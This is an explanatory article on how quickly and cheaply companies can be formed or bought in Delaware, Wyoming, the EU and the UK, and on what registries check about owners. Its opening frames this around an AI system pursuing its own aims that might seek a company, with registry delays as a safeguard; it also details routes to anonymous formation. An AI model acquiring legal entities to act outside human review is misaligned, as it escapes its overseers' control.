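# How fast a company can be formed or bought, and what that means for an AI that wants one

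## What a company is, and when it is ready to use

A company is an organization that the law treats as a person. It can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued in its own name, and it continues to exist after its founders sell their shares or die. Nearly every large business in a market economy is a company, and so are most small ones with more than one owner. A company comes into existence when a registry, the public office that records companies, files a short set of papers. To avoid that wait, a buyer can purchase a company that somebody else has already registered. Owners who don't want to appear as the company's head can pay other people to serve as directors.

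For more than twenty years, economists have measured how long it takes to form a company, mostly as a measure of red tape. AI gives a new reason to do so. A company is the usual way for something other than a human to hold money and make binding agreements, so an AI system that pursued its own aims might well try to get one. Software can fill in the forms in seconds, but it then has to wait for registry clerks, tax offices and bank staff who keep office hours. During that wait, someone may review the application and reject it. How well this works as a safeguard depends on how long each wait lasts and how many of them an applicant can avoid.

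### What people get from a company

Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, find the same five features in the company law of almost every important economy: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management by a board, and ownership by the people who put in the capital. In an invented example, Ruth and Milo rent out kayaks on the Delaware coast, at first in their own names. They own the boats together, they both sign the lease on the boathouse, and if the business fails, the landlord can go after Ruth's savings for the unpaid rent. Then they form Saltmarsh Kayaks, Inc. and transfer the boats and the lease to it.

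The boats now belong to the company. If Ruth runs up debts of her own, her creditors cannot seize them, a protection that Armour and colleagues call entity shielding. Ruth also cannot withdraw her share of the boats at will and force a sale. Limited liability protects the owners from the company's creditors, so a landlord who signs with Saltmarsh can claim what Saltmarsh owns but not what Ruth and Milo own privately.

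Limited liability is now very common, but a company can exist without it. Californian shareholders were personally liable for their corporations' debts until 1931. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, stockholders (the American word for shareholders) do not owe the company's debts unless the founding document or their own conduct makes them liable. If Milo sends out a boat he knows is unsafe, he may be personally liable. Armour and colleagues doubt that owners should have this protection at all against people the company injures. A landlord can ask a thinly funded company for a bigger deposit before dealing with it, but a swimmer hit by one of Milo's kayaks has no chance to arrange any protection beforehand.

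Shares also make a business easier to sell. Most contracts cannot pass to a new party unless the other side agrees, so if Ruth and Milo traded as individuals, they would need consent from the landlord, the insurer and the boat supplier before they could sell the business. With a company, they can sell the shares and the contracts stay with Saltmarsh, although some landlords and lenders have a clause requiring their consent to a change of control. The debts stay with the company too, so a buyer has to take them into account. The company does not need to be wound up when it is sold, because a Delaware corporation lasts indefinitely unless its founding document sets an end date.

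### Who is who

Ruth put up most of the money and holds 70 percent of the shares. Milo holds the rest. As shareholders, they elect the directors, who manage the company and appoint its officers. Milo is the only director. Ruth cannot sign a lease for Saltmarsh merely because she owns most of it, since company law gives managers the power to bind the company. She can, however, vote Milo out. If they had chosen a limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible American form, they would be members instead of shareholders, and could run the business themselves or appoint managers to run it.

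Saltmarsh also needs a registered agent, a person or firm with a local address that receives official papers for it. The agent has no say in the business. A landlord with a claim against Saltmarsh can deliver the papers to the agent's address instead of tracking down the owners. Many registered agents are corporate service providers, businesses that form companies for others and sell them addresses, directors' services or ready-made companies.

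Now suppose that Ruth holds her Saltmarsh shares through Fennimore Holdings, a company that she alone owns. Saltmarsh's list of shareholders then shows Fennimore and Milo. Ruth is still the beneficial owner of the 70 percent, meaning the human who ultimately owns or controls it. Similarly, a nominee director formally holds a seat on the board but acts on someone else's instructions.

Saltmarsh's filing doesn't have to include any of this. Delaware requires the certificate of incorporation, the document that founds a corporation, to give the company's name, its registered agent and address, its purpose ("any lawful act or activity" will do), its authorized shares, and the name and address of the incorporator, who signs it. The incorporator can be an employee of a service provider who never deals with the company again. The certificate has to name the first directors only if the incorporator's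 powers end on filing, and it doesn't have to identify an owner.

### Three meanings of "having a company"

When Milo tells a friend that he has a company, he could mean that Saltmarsh legally exists, that it can take a customer's payment, or that a supplier would give it credit. These stages may be months or years apart.

A Delaware corporation exists from its filing date, which under the Delaware Code is normally when the office receives the signed certificate and the fees. If Milo delivers the papers on Monday and the office stamps them on Thursday, Saltmarsh has existed since Monday, though Milo has no proof of this until Thursday. If the office refuses the certificate because of an error, it may suspend the filing, and Milo keeps his Monday date if he sends a correct version within five business days of the notice. Founders can also ask for a start date up to 90 days after filing, so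 they can file in early October for a company meant to begin on 1 January.

A newly filed corporation may not have directors yet. If so, the incorporator runs it, adopts the bylaws (its internal rules) and elects the board. The law requires two days' notice of the meeting where this happens, but the people entitled to notice can waive it, or sign a written consent instead of meeting. A sole founder can finish all of this in a few minutes.

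Saltmarsh still cannot deposit its takings. In this reference, a usable company is one that is registered, has a tax number, and can receive and send money. In the United States the tax number is the Employer Identification Number (EIN), issued by the federal tax authority, not by Delaware. Before opening an account, a bank or payment firm carries out customer due diligence, which means checking the company, its owners and its business. This includes identity verification, which is proof, by document or biometric check, that a named person exists and is the one applying. The bank or payment firm also tends to ask the ownership questions that the certificate left out. Registering in an hour does not make these checks any faster.

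Earning the trust of others takes a company longest. A lender or wholesale supplier may want to see accounts, tax returns, and several years of bills paid on time. A company can't get this record from an office or pay a fee to build it faster. A buyer can get an older company, though. Service providers register companies and keep them inactive to sell later. The buyer of one of these shelf companies gets an old registration date but no trading history. A shell company is any company, new or old, without significant operations or assets. A shelf company is therefore a shell until its buyer does something with it, but many shells are not for sale and have ordinary, lawful uses, such as holding a building or a trademark.

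### How to read a stated time

European Union rules require member states to complete the online formation of a company within five working days if all the founders are human and use the official template, and within ten working days in other cases. The count starts on the day the authority has every document in proper form or the day the founders pay the fee or the share capital, whichever is later.

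Suppose Ruth and Milo start forming Saltmarsh in a member state on Monday the 1st. The ten-day limit applies because one of the founders, Fennimore Holdings, is not a human being. They spend three days settling the shares and finding documents, and submit everything on Thursday the 4th. On Monday the 8th they notice that the payment failed, and they pay again. The ten working days run from that second payment, so the deadline is Monday the 22nd if no public holiday intervenes. If the registry finishes that day, it has met its deadline, though the founders have waited three weeks. If it ran late, the directive would entitle them to be told why. If an official had grounds to suspect a false identity, the official could ask them to appear in person, and the ten days would not start until they had done so.

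Figures for two countries may use different kinds of day, so they should be checked before they are compared. Ten working days is at least fourteen calendar days. Some offices quote their service in hours. If those are business hours, a 24-hour service at an office open eight hours a day takes three working days, which is five calendar days if the order goes in on a Thursday morning, because of the weekend.

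Published formation times may be promises or observations, and many that look like observations are estimates. The best known come from Doing Business, a World Bank project that began in 2002 and covered 190 economies in its final study in 2019, according to the Bank's *More about us* page. The Bank's *Starting a Business methodology* says that times are in calendar days, and that the time for each step is the median of what incorporation lawyers or notaries estimated it took in practice. The method assumes that the founder knows every requirement in advance and wastes no time, and it excludes the hours spent preparing forms. Where a founder could legally pay for faster service, the Bank used the faster time if that improved the country's score. It counted opening a bank account only where a later step required one, so in some countries the published time ends well before the company is usable.

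Most of these choices make the figures too low for an ordinary founder, and the World Bank's *DB17 Data Notes* acknowledge that a step may take longer when a business lacks information or cannot follow up promptly. One choice can make the figures too high, because a step that a founder could complete entirely online counted as at least half a day, even if it was an automated registration that took ten minutes.

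ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, reported that the World Bank discontinued the rankings after an independent probe found that senior leaders had pressed staff to alter data in China's favour. The probe also cited irregularities that had helped Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. It is therefore worth checking whether a figure for "days to start a business" comes from this series.

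The Bank's replacement, Business Ready (B-READY), tries to separate the law as written from what happens in practice. Under the World Bank's *General Methodology*, it records registration times for domestic and foreign firms separately. *B-READY 2025* (2025) gives averages across 101 economies of about 66 points out of 100 for the quality of the rules and 60 for how easily firms can comply with them and use public services. These averages cover ten topics, from starting a business to insolvency, so they show that practice lags behind the rules, but not by how many days at a registry.

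According to Newswav's *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report*, the Philippine agency ARTA, citing the Bank's figures, put the average time to register a domestic firm at about 75 days in 2024 and 53 in 2025. For a foreign firm, it was about 106 and 77.5 days. ARTA is not a neutral source on its own country's progress, and the Bank was still refining its method in those years, so part of the improvement may come from changes in measurement. The gap between domestic and foreign firms is probably more reliable. Registering a foreign firm took over 40 percent longer in both years.

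Finally, a stated time covers only the period between filing and registration, and registries do different amounts of work in that time. The United Nations' *Registration of a business* contrasts registries that simply record what an applicant sends with registries that first check whether the business meets the legal criteria. A recording registry will nearly always look faster, but some of the time it saves may be lost later, when a bank has to ask questions that no official asked. Delaware's registry mostly just records. Its Secretary of State files a certificate that arrives in proper form with the fees, and is not liable if the contents are inaccurate.

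## Registering a company in Delaware or Wyoming

Suppose Ruth and Milo want a second company, an LLC called Saltmarsh Storage, to own a storage shed so that a lawsuit over the shed can't reach the boats. Delaware and Wyoming each charge a little over $100 to register it. Wyoming registers it immediately if they file online, while Delaware puts it in a queue unless they pay to move up.

### Filing in Delaware

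Milo first chooses a name for his LLC. The Delaware Code requires the name to contain "Limited Liability Company" or an abbreviation such as LLC, and to be distinguishable from the names already on the register. Searching the register is free, according to Rho's *Delaware Division of Corporations* (2026), a guide from a financial services firm. A founder who isn't ready to file can reserve a name for 120 days for $75. Milo plans to file that morning, so he doesn't reserve one.

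The LLC also needs a registered agent with a Delaware address. Ruth and Milo live there, so one of them could do this for free. A founder elsewhere has to hire an agent. Formation Requirements, an anonymous guide site, puts the price at $50 to $150 a year and says most commercial agents can start the same day. The site is a weak source, so the price range is only a rough guide.

The certificate of formation, which creates the LLC, is even shorter than a corporation's certificate. It includes the LLC's name, the address of its registered office, and the name and address of its registered agent. One authorized person signs it, and it doesn't have to list members, managers or a purpose. Ruth and Milo will record who owns what in a private agreement, which they can sign before or after the filing and never have to show the registry.

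Milo can send the certificate by post or through the state's online portal for the same price, according to BizReport's *How Long Does It Take To Form An LLC In Delaware?* (2026). The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Division of Corporations Fee Schedule* (2026), which the state revised on 1 August, lists that price as $110. A corporation pays $109 or more, depending on its stock. No LLC document takes effect in Delaware until the filer has paid the fee. Saltmarsh Storage will normally exist from the day the office has received both a correct certificate and the fee, just as Saltmarsh Kayaks did.

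Milo then decides how quickly he wants the state to process the certificate. The prices below come from the August schedule, and the cut-off hours are those the Delaware Division of Corporations was publishing in June 2026.

| Service | Surcharge for a new company | Order must arrive by (Eastern time) | Legal maximum since 1 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | $50 | 7 p.m. | $300 |
| Same day | $100 | 2 p.m. | $500 |
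| 2 hours | $500 | 7 p.m. | $1,500 |
| 1 hour | $1,000 | 9 p.m. | $2,500 |
| 30 minutes | $1,500 (filing agents' figure, not on the state's schedule) | 9 p.m. (filing agent's figure) | $10,000 |

The 24-hour service returns orders by the next business day, so an order that arrives on Friday morning may not come back until Monday. A one-hour order that just misses the Friday cut-off will probably take about 60 hours, because the office normally doesn't reopen until 8 a.m. on Monday.

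Cogency Global, a firm that files documents for clients, listed the 30-minute service in May 2024. According to *Delaware Delays*, an undated post by Capitol Services, another filing firm, the state doesn't guarantee the half hour. It puts the order ahead of all others, and if it misses the target, it charges the price of the slower service it provided. Capitol Services' own cut-off for one-hour orders was 5:45 p.m., more than three hours before the state's deadline, so a founder who files through a firm may have less time to submit an order than the registry allows.

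The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 400*, approved on 21 May 2026, raised the legal maximum fee for one-hour service from $1,000 to $2,500 and for 30-minute service from $7,500 to $10,000. The 30-minute maximum also covers what the law firm Shumaker's *Delawares New Fee and Tax Increases* (2026) lists as "Global and Emergency Filing Services", which may explain why it is so far above the $1,500 that agents quote.

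The surcharges for new companies are the same in the August 2026 version of the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Division of Corporations Fee Schedule* as in the 2024 version. The state can now raise them up to the new limits by publishing another schedule, without further legislation. The same act increased the annual tax on an LLC from $300 to $400. According to Capitol Services' *Delaware Fee and Annual Tax Changes*, the higher tax applies to 2026 and is first due in 2027.

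### Waiting without the surcharge

Delaware doesn't promise a time for ordinary filings. Its Division of Corporations says times vary with the volume of work, so the published estimates come from firms that form companies for clients. Many of these firms also sell faster filing, which gives them a reason to emphasize delays.

In January 2022, according to Gust's *Delaware Division of Corporations Filing Delays*, ordinary orders were taking nearly a month instead of the usual few days, and paid next-day orders were taking a week or two. Harbor Compliance's *State Agencies Experience Ongoing Filing Delays*, an undated page from the pandemic period, put ordinary filings two to three months behind and 24-hour filings one or two days behind. Delays were much shorter by February 2023. Harvard Business Services' *Delaware Filing status* (2023) shows the state processing filings from 9 February on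 14 February, a lag of three business days.

BizReport estimated 10 to 15 business days in March 2026, while Bizee's undated *Delaware incorporation fees* gives five weeks. Two to five weeks is a reasonable planning figure, but it isn't guaranteed. The state handles paid expedited orders first, so on a busy day, later expedited orders can delay an ordinary filing.

A long wait mostly delays the proof that the company exists. Saltmarsh Storage could be a month old before Milo had a stamped certificate to show anybody. That still holds him up, because the state can refuse to issue other documents while a filing is pending, such as the certificate of good standing, which confirms that a company exists and has paid its taxes. Cogency Global notes that some banks ask for this certificate before they open an account.

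Errors add to the wait. The office will send back a certificate if the company's name is too close to an existing one or lacks the required ending, the agent's details are missing, or nobody has signed it. In a backlog, Milo might not hear about a mistake for weeks, and his five business days to correct it would start only then.

For $350, the Division will check a draft before filing, a service called preclearance. The Division had stopped offering it when Capitol Services wrote its post about delays, so the post's figure of "over a month behind" describes an earlier period. Like the ordinary review, preclearance doesn't check whether the contents are true.

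### Filing in Wyoming

The steps in Wyoming are much the same. Milo would search for the name, appoint an agent with a Wyoming address, fill in the articles of organization (Wyoming's name for the certificate) and pay. The Wyoming Secretary of State charges $100, plus $2 for paying online by card. Northwest Registered Agent, a commercial provider, gives the card fee as $4.

A Wyoming LLC is active as soon as its founder completes the online filing, so any official review happens after the company exists. Delaware's one-hour service costs ten times Wyoming's filing fee and is still slower.

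Founders who file on paper in Wyoming wait up to 15 business days. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 36* (2026) has allowed the state to charge up to $5,000 for faster handling since 1 July, and the Wyoming Secretary of State set the price at $1,400 for the same day and $700 for the next business day. This makes no difference to most new companies, because the service excludes anything that a founder can file online, including a new LLC. It also excludes names that need approval from another agency, such as the state's Division of Banking, so founders who want those names have to wait for the agency.

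The organizer who signs an LLC's articles can be an outsider, like the incorporator of a Delaware corporation. Northwest Registered Agent will sign for its clients and gets no control over the company by doing so. The public record therefore shows an organizer, an agent and some addresses, but doesn't have to name any of the LLC's members.

The LLC files an annual report by the first day of the month in which it was formed. LLC Attorney's *The Complete Guide to Setting Up an LLC in Wyoming* gives a minimum fee of $60, with a higher fee for companies with large assets in the state. The report doesn't have to list the LLC's members either. If the fee goes unpaid for 60 days, the state can dissolve the company, according to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Limited Liability Company Instructions*.

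### Wyoming's argument over registered agents

Many companies registered in Wyoming share a few addresses. *Registered agent reform bill killed in House committee* (Beaudet) describes a 4,125-square-foot office building at 30 North Gould Street in Sheridan, where registered agents represent hundreds of thousands of businesses. Sheridan's police, chamber of commerce and local newspaper receive many calls every year about suspected scams by companies at that address.

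A registered agent in Wyoming must have contact information for each company, but doesn't have to know who owns it. Secretary of State Chuck Gray called this bar "somewhat low" in WyoFile's *Senate panel advances bill to increase accountability for commercial registered agents*.

Wolters Kluwer summarizes two changes the legislature made in 2025. The state has been able to dissolve a company for giving false or fraudulent information to its agent since 28 February 2025, and to dissolve some companies that a foreign adversary owns or controls since 1 July 2025. It can use either power only if someone discovers the false information or foreign ownership after the company has formed. The first power is also limited because an agent who never asks about a company's owners will not receive false answers about them.

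A 2026 bill, Senate File 82, would have gone further by requiring agents to keep the names and addresses of each company's owners. It exempted companies with more than 100 owners and those with a fixed place of business in the state. The Senate passed it on 18 February, according to FastDemocracy's *Duties of registered agents-amendments* (2026), but a House committee killed it by voting to postpone it until after the session.

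Beaudet reported that Gray had testified that the state received more than 830,000 business filings in fiscal 2025, worth about $59.6 million, and had estimated that the bill could cut filings by 35 to 40 percent. If revenue fell in proportion, Wyoming would lose between $21 million and $24 million a year. Beaudet also reported the objections of David Pope, an accountant and registered agent, who said that the losses would come from honest owners who wanted privacy, and that the bill wouldn't have caught the fraudulent ones. Pope has a business interest in the question, but he has a point, because the bill as described would have required agents to store names but not to check that they were real. He preferred software like the system Nevada introduced in 2023, which looks for suspicious patterns across managers and agents.

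The state is still checking agents under the existing rules. According to K2 Radio's *Wyoming’s Business Playground Faces Its Biggest Audit Yet*, Gray's office began visiting large agents on 18 March 2026, including those at 30 North Gould Street. The auditors checked whether agents were at their listed addresses during business hours and kept the required records. An agent could pass that audit without being able to name the owner of any company it represents.

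### What neither state asks

Delaware and Wyoming can both register Saltmarsh Storage without knowing that Ruth exists. Neither state asks for a list of owners, a passport or driving licence, a date of birth, or evidence that the person signing is who they claim to be. Delaware does require an LLC to give its agent the name, business address and telephone number of a human contact, but that person can be an employee or someone else the company has chosen to receive messages, and doesn't have to own any of the company.

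An investigator who asked either registry about Saltmarsh Storage would get the agent's name and address, and the agent might then supply Milo's telephone number. Finding Ruth would take another step, such as asking Milo or the company's bank. Some agents ask their customers for more than the law requires, and a card payment can be traced to the cardholder, but neither is the same as a registry checking an owner's identity before it creates the company.

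### The Corporate Transparency Act

Congress tried to fill this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021. It required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects information on money laundering. The act covered most small companies formed through a state filing, and foreign companies that registered to do business in a state. It exempted 23 kinds of organization, including banks, listed companies and larger firms with American staff and offices.

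A company had to report each owner's name, date of birth, home address and identity document number, with an image of the document. The Act counted as an owner anyone who held at least 25 percent of the company or had substantial control over it. Saltmarsh Kayaks would have had to report both Ruth and Milo. Ruth's holding company would not have kept her out of the report, because the Act also covered people who owned their share through another company.

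Companies began reporting their owners under the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2024. Those formed that year had 90 days to report, and those formed later had 30. The Act therefore didn't slow registration, and a company could trade for weeks before its report was due. The Act was useful because it gave investigators, but not the public, a record to search afterwards.

Business owners challenged the Act in several courts. In March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama ruled that Congress had exceeded its powers, but the ruling protected only the plaintiffs. That December a judge in Texas blocked the duty nationwide, a few weeks before the deadline for older companies. The Supreme Court lifted that order in January 2025, and in February another Texas judge suspended a similar order he had issued. FinCEN then set a new deadline of 21 March.

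American companies never had to meet it. On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the duty against US citizens or domestic companies. On 21 March FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business in a state still had to report, but they could leave out owners who were US persons. In December 2025 a federal appeals court reversed the Alabama decision and upheld the Act, but FinCEN had already exempted most of the companies the Act was written to cover.

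The exemption appears to have lasted into 2026. *Wyoming Secretary of State filings, deadlines, and how to do them right* (2026), a guide from the filing company File.Business, includes a notice that US entities are exempt under the 2025 rule. A vendor's notice is weak evidence of current federal law, and FinCEN could restore the reporting requirement, so anyone relying on the exemption should check the current rule. While the exemption lasts, an American company can form without telling its state or FinCEN who owns it.

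### Filing at 10 a.m. on a Monday

In this example, Milo has a company name and registered agent ready and files at 10 a.m. local time, in a month without public holidays. The costs below are what he pays the state that day.

| Route | Paid to the state | Registration complete |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware, 1 hour | $1,110 | Monday, 11 a.m. |
| Delaware, 2 hours | $610 | Monday, noon |
| Delaware, same day | $210 | Monday |
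| Delaware, 24 hours | $160 | Tuesday |
| Delaware, no surcharge | $110 | Two to three weeks later (BizReport) or five weeks later (Bizee) |
| Wyoming, online | $102 to $104 | Monday, as soon as he finishes the online filing |
| Wyoming, on paper | $100 | Up to three weeks after the form arrives |

In Delaware, a hired agent would add $50 to $150. Milo may also want a certificate of good standing, which costs $50, or $100 with same-day service. The Division returns orders by regular mail unless the customer provides a FedEx or UPS account number, so a founder who files directly could pay $1,000 for one-hour service and then wait days for the paper. In Wyoming, Milo would have to hire an agent, and Bizee's *Wyoming LLC* lists one as free for the first year and $119 a year after that.

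Forming a company is cheaper and faster in Wyoming than in Delaware. Maintaining one is also cheaper in Wyoming, at about $179 a year for the minimum annual report fee and Bizee's registered agent, compared with $400 a year in Delaware tax before any agent's fee.

But the shed is in Delaware, and a Wyoming LLC that does business there has to register with Delaware as a foreign company. Registration costs another $200, and Milo would have to wait in the Delaware queue again, with the same surcharges for faster processing. The LLC would then owe Delaware's $400 annual tax as well as its Wyoming costs, about $579 a year. Wyoming's speed is most useful to a company with no particular place of business.

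## Registering a company in the United Kingdom

Unlike Delaware and Wyoming, the UK registry, Companies House, checks who a founder is before registering a company. It has done so since 18 November 2025 and still usually registers a company within a day.

In the invented example, Milo's sister Hannah lives in Whitstable, on the coast of Kent, and wants to rent out kayaks there through a company, Saltmarsh Whitstable Ltd. She will be its only director and own 60 percent of the shares. Ruth, in Delaware, will provide some of the money and own the other 40 percent.

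### The online application

Hannah has to prove her identity before she can apply. The online check takes a few minutes, according to *Companies House ID verification*, a guide from the accountants' body ACCA. She receives an 11-character code as soon as the check succeeds, according to Companies House's *Making identity verification simple, secure and trusted* (2025). The code is personal to her, so she can use it again if she later becomes a director of another company.

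The remaining steps are in *Set up a private limited company*, the government's guide. Hannah chooses a name and gives the company an office address. If she uses her home address, it becomes public. She enters her code as the director. If there were a second director, she would need that person's code too. She also prepares the memorandum of association, in which the founders declare that they want to form the company, and the articles of association, which are the company's internal rules.

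She then has to list the people with significant control (PSCs), roughly the British legal term for beneficial owners. Anyone with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes counts, so she lists herself and Ruth.

Hannah pays £100 by card. Companies House usually registers the company within 24 hours, though the government doesn't specify whether that includes weekends. Companies House then issues a certificate of incorporation, which shows the company's number and date of formation. In most cases the application sets the company up for Corporation Tax, but Hannah still has to open a bank account before she can use the company. Some of the registry's online services were down from 12 to 16 June 2026, which may have kept some founders from applying.

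### By post or on the same day

Hannah could instead post a paper form, the IN01, with a cheque for £124. Postal applications take 8 to 10 days, and paper applicants also have to verify their identity, according to Companies House's *Register a private or public company (IN01)*. Few founders have a reason to apply by post, but a company that wants to leave "limited" out of its name has to.

Same-day service costs £156, and Companies House offers it only through filing software, so Hannah would have to buy a suitable program or hire a formation agent. The software company IRIS (2021) told its customers that the deadline for same-day applications would move from 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. that August. The deadline is earlier around holidays. For Christmas 2026, Companies House set it at noon on Thursday 24 December and warned that it might not process later applications until Tuesday 29 December.

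| Route | Fee | Time to registration |
|---|---|---|
| Online | £100 | Usually within 24 hours |
| Same day, through software | £156 | That day, if the application arrives before the cut-off |
| Post | £124 | 8 to 10 days |

An agent may be slower than the registry. According to Uniwide's *Guaranteed same day company formation*, the agent cannot submit an application until the customer has passed the agent's anti-money-laundering checks. The agent first tries to confirm the customer's identity electronically, and asks for documents if that fails. The same-day guarantee doesn't cover customers who have not yet passed.

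The standard UK service is about as fast as Delaware's 24-hour service, which costs a total of $160. Paying the extra £56 for same-day service saves Hannah at most a day in an ordinary week.

### Who has to prove their identity

There are two ways to pass the check. The first is GOV.UK One Login, the government's free sign-in service. People who can't finish online can enter their photo ID details there and take the document to a Post Office, where staff scan it and take a photograph. The result usually arrives by email within a day of the visit, according to *Companies House PSC verification*, a guide by the formation agent Rapid Formations.

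The second way is to use an Authorised Corporate Service Provider, often an accountant, solicitor or formation agent. The provider examines the person's documents, reports the result to Companies House, and may charge a fee. Providers must have a UK base and a UK anti-money-laundering supervisor, and Companies House can suspend them. By 31 March 2026, people had completed about 3 million checks through One Login and 783,000 through providers, according to Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

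The second way is reliable only if the provider does its work well. The annual report describes three linked companies that helped overseas clients register more than 11,000 UK companies without proper checks. Many of the registered companies had no real presence in the country. The High Court wound up the three linked companies. They may never have been authorised to verify identities, but the case shows how many companies one careless group can create.

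Directors and owners have different deadlines for verifying their identity. Companies House will not register Saltmarsh Whitstable until Hannah, a director, has verified hers, but Ruth, who is an owner and not a director, has until 14 days after registration. She would have the same 14 days if she owned every share, so a company can legally exist for up to two weeks before its owner has proved who she is.

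People who were already directors or PSCs when the rule began had a transition year, from 18 November 2025 to 17 November 2026. Directors had to verify in time for their company's next confirmation statement due in that year, an annual filing that confirms the company's details. Members of limited liability partnerships, a British form that many law and accountancy firms use, must also verify.

According to the law firm CMS, the check doesn't yet cover several groups, including companies that serve as directors of other companies, legal entities that count as PSCs, limited partnerships, and people who file documents for others.

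The last of these gaps will stay open longest. In March 2026, Irwin Mitchell's *Identity verification* (2026) reported that the government had delayed checks on filers to at least November 2026. In August, *Companies House* (2026), from the accountants' body ICAEW, reported a further delay to no earlier than November 2027, because Companies House needed more time to change all its filing services. Companies House will give at least six months' notice. Its statistics release of July 2026 describes filers as covered since 2025, which doesn't fit this timetable. Until the checks start, Hannah can give her code to anyone she trusts to file for her, and that person won't have to prove who they are.

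The check also has limits for the people it does cover. Companies House acknowledges that it makes impersonation much harder "but not impossible", and the check can't show whether a genuine, verified director actually runs the company. In March 2026 the registry discovered that somebody had used social media to find people in one Northern Irish community, paid them for their personal details, and used those details to set up fraudulent companies. Companies House responded by flagging every application from the area for extra checks, which may have delayed honest founders who lived there.

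### Did registrations fall by 30 percent?

Registrations fell after the check took effect, which could mean that it stopped false applications, put off honest founders, or both. City AM's *New Companies House ID rule triggers 30 per cent slump in registrations*, citing The Times, reported 18,199 new companies in the week before the rule took effect and fewer than 13,000 in each of the five weeks before Christmas. Graham Barrow, a specialist in corporate filings and fraud, told The Times that he had expected a large drop and that it was overdue, because many earlier registrations had been worthless.

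The official figures show a smaller fall. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK October to December 2025* (2026) counts 184,888 new companies, 14.4 percent fewer than in the previous quarter but 2 percent more than a year earlier. The table also includes the next two quarters, using figures from Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK January to March 2026* (2026) and *Incorporated companies in the UK* (2026), which covers April to June. The weekly averages are calculated from the totals.

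| Quarter | New companies | Average per week | Change on previous quarter | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 215,982 | 16,400 | | |
| October to December 2025 | 184,888 | 14,100 | −14.4% | +2.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 204,612 | 15,900 | +10.7% | −3.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 192,287 | 14,800 | −6.0% | about −8% |

The final figure is an estimate. Companies House counted 815,280 new companies in the year to March 2026, and subtracting the other three quarters leaves about 209,800 for April to June 2025. The registry changed its statistical method in July 2026, so the comparison is rough.

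The press figure and the official one can both be right because they cover different periods. The rule applied for only the last 44 of the 92 days from October to December, so the quarterly total mixes weeks with and without it. The press comparison also starts from an unusually busy week, with 18,199 registrations, about 11 percent above the previous quarter's weekly average. Some founders probably hurried to file before the check began, which would also have left fewer applications for the weeks afterwards.

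Registrations are usually low in late autumn anyway. From October to December 2024, with no compulsory check, Companies House registered about 13,800 companies a week. Fewer than 13,000 a week is a fall of at least 6 percent, which is real but much smaller than 30 percent.

The later decline has other possible causes too. The online fee doubled from £50 to £100 on 1 February 2026, as ICAEW's *Significant hikes to Companies House fees in 2026* (2025) had announced, and the higher fee may discourage people from registering companies in bulk or on a whim. The property market has also weakened. Landlord Knowledge's *Cyborg Finance* (2026) reports that a mortgage broker's count of new property companies rose 1 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and fell 22.8 percent in the third, and links the change to taxes and mortgage costs. The identity check was in force in both quarters, so it can't easily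 explain the difference.

The official figures fit a lasting drop of a few percent in company registrations much better than one of 30 percent, and the fee rise may account for part of the drop. The figures can't show how many of the companies that were never registered would have been honest.

### The results after one year

Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), a press release from 18 November, reports that around 90 percent of live companies had complied. According to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026), 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements tied to their confirmation statement by 11 November, and another 11.4 percent were on what the registry calls a compliance or enforcement pathway. A company on that pathway may have received only a warning.

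The registry also counted 12.18 million verified appointments, about 83 percent of those on the register. Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year* (2026) points out that appointments are roles, so someone who directs five companies counts five times. The verification process led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data.

Companies House also screens applications for signs of fraud. In the year to March 2026 it prevented 9,556 incorporations, roughly one for every 85 companies it registered, up from 2,302 the year before. ABC Money reports a further 2,700 or so, apparently between April and October 2026. If that period is right, the monthly rate has halved, from about 800 to about 390. The identity check may now deter people who would once have applied and been caught, or the screening may catch a smaller share of fraudulent applications.

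Enforcement against people who ignore the rule has been slow, and the fines have been small. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reports, from a freedom-of-information request, that the registry sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November 2025 and May 2026. ABC Money counted 131 convictions by November for failing to file a confirmation statement, with an unverified identity as an aggravating factor. The fines totalled £32,745, an average of £250 each.

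The first convictions for the identity offences themselves came on 16 September 2026, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). A London court fined three directors £80, £166 and £307, plus costs and surcharges. Two had continued to act as directors without verifying their identities. The third, who received the largest fine, had verified his own identity but failed to stop an unverified colleague from acting as a director.

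Penalties of this size are unlikely to deter anyone who expects to make a lot of money from a fraudulent company. The registry's refusal to register a new company without a verified director probably matters more, since it takes effect before the company exists and doesn't require a prosecution. The registry also plans to put public notes on the records of companies that have missed the deadline, which could cause them problems with banks and suppliers.

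### Companies that stopped filing

In September 2026 the software firm Shareflo published an analysis that seemed to show thousands of false directors on the older part of the register. The Financial Times reviewed the analysis, and Realtid's *Kalle Anka i styrelsen* (2026) describes how it worked. The Swedish title means "Donald Duck on the board", after a name someone had once registered as a director.

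Shareflo searched about 3 million private companies active on 1 September for those whose confirmation statement was then between one and twelve months late. It found 56,710, 139 percent more than in September 2025. By 19 September just under 39,000 were still late. In 5,321 of these, the directors had verified their identities for other companies, which left 33,675 with no sign of a verified director.

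These companies had a year's warning and had filed on time the year before. Shareflo concluded that part of the increase was probably due to directors who could not verify their identities because they were not who they claimed to be. This suspicion is reasonable, but a late filing doesn't prove that any particular director lied about their identity.

Companies House rejects a confirmation statement unless all the company's directors have verified their identities. A company with three genuine directors will therefore file late if one of them is ill, abroad or careless and has not verified, even if it would have filed on time in 2025. The rule would have increased late filings even if every director on the register were real. More than 17,000 of the companies on Shareflo's list dropped off it within 18 days because they either filed or left the register, so many of them may only have been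 slow.

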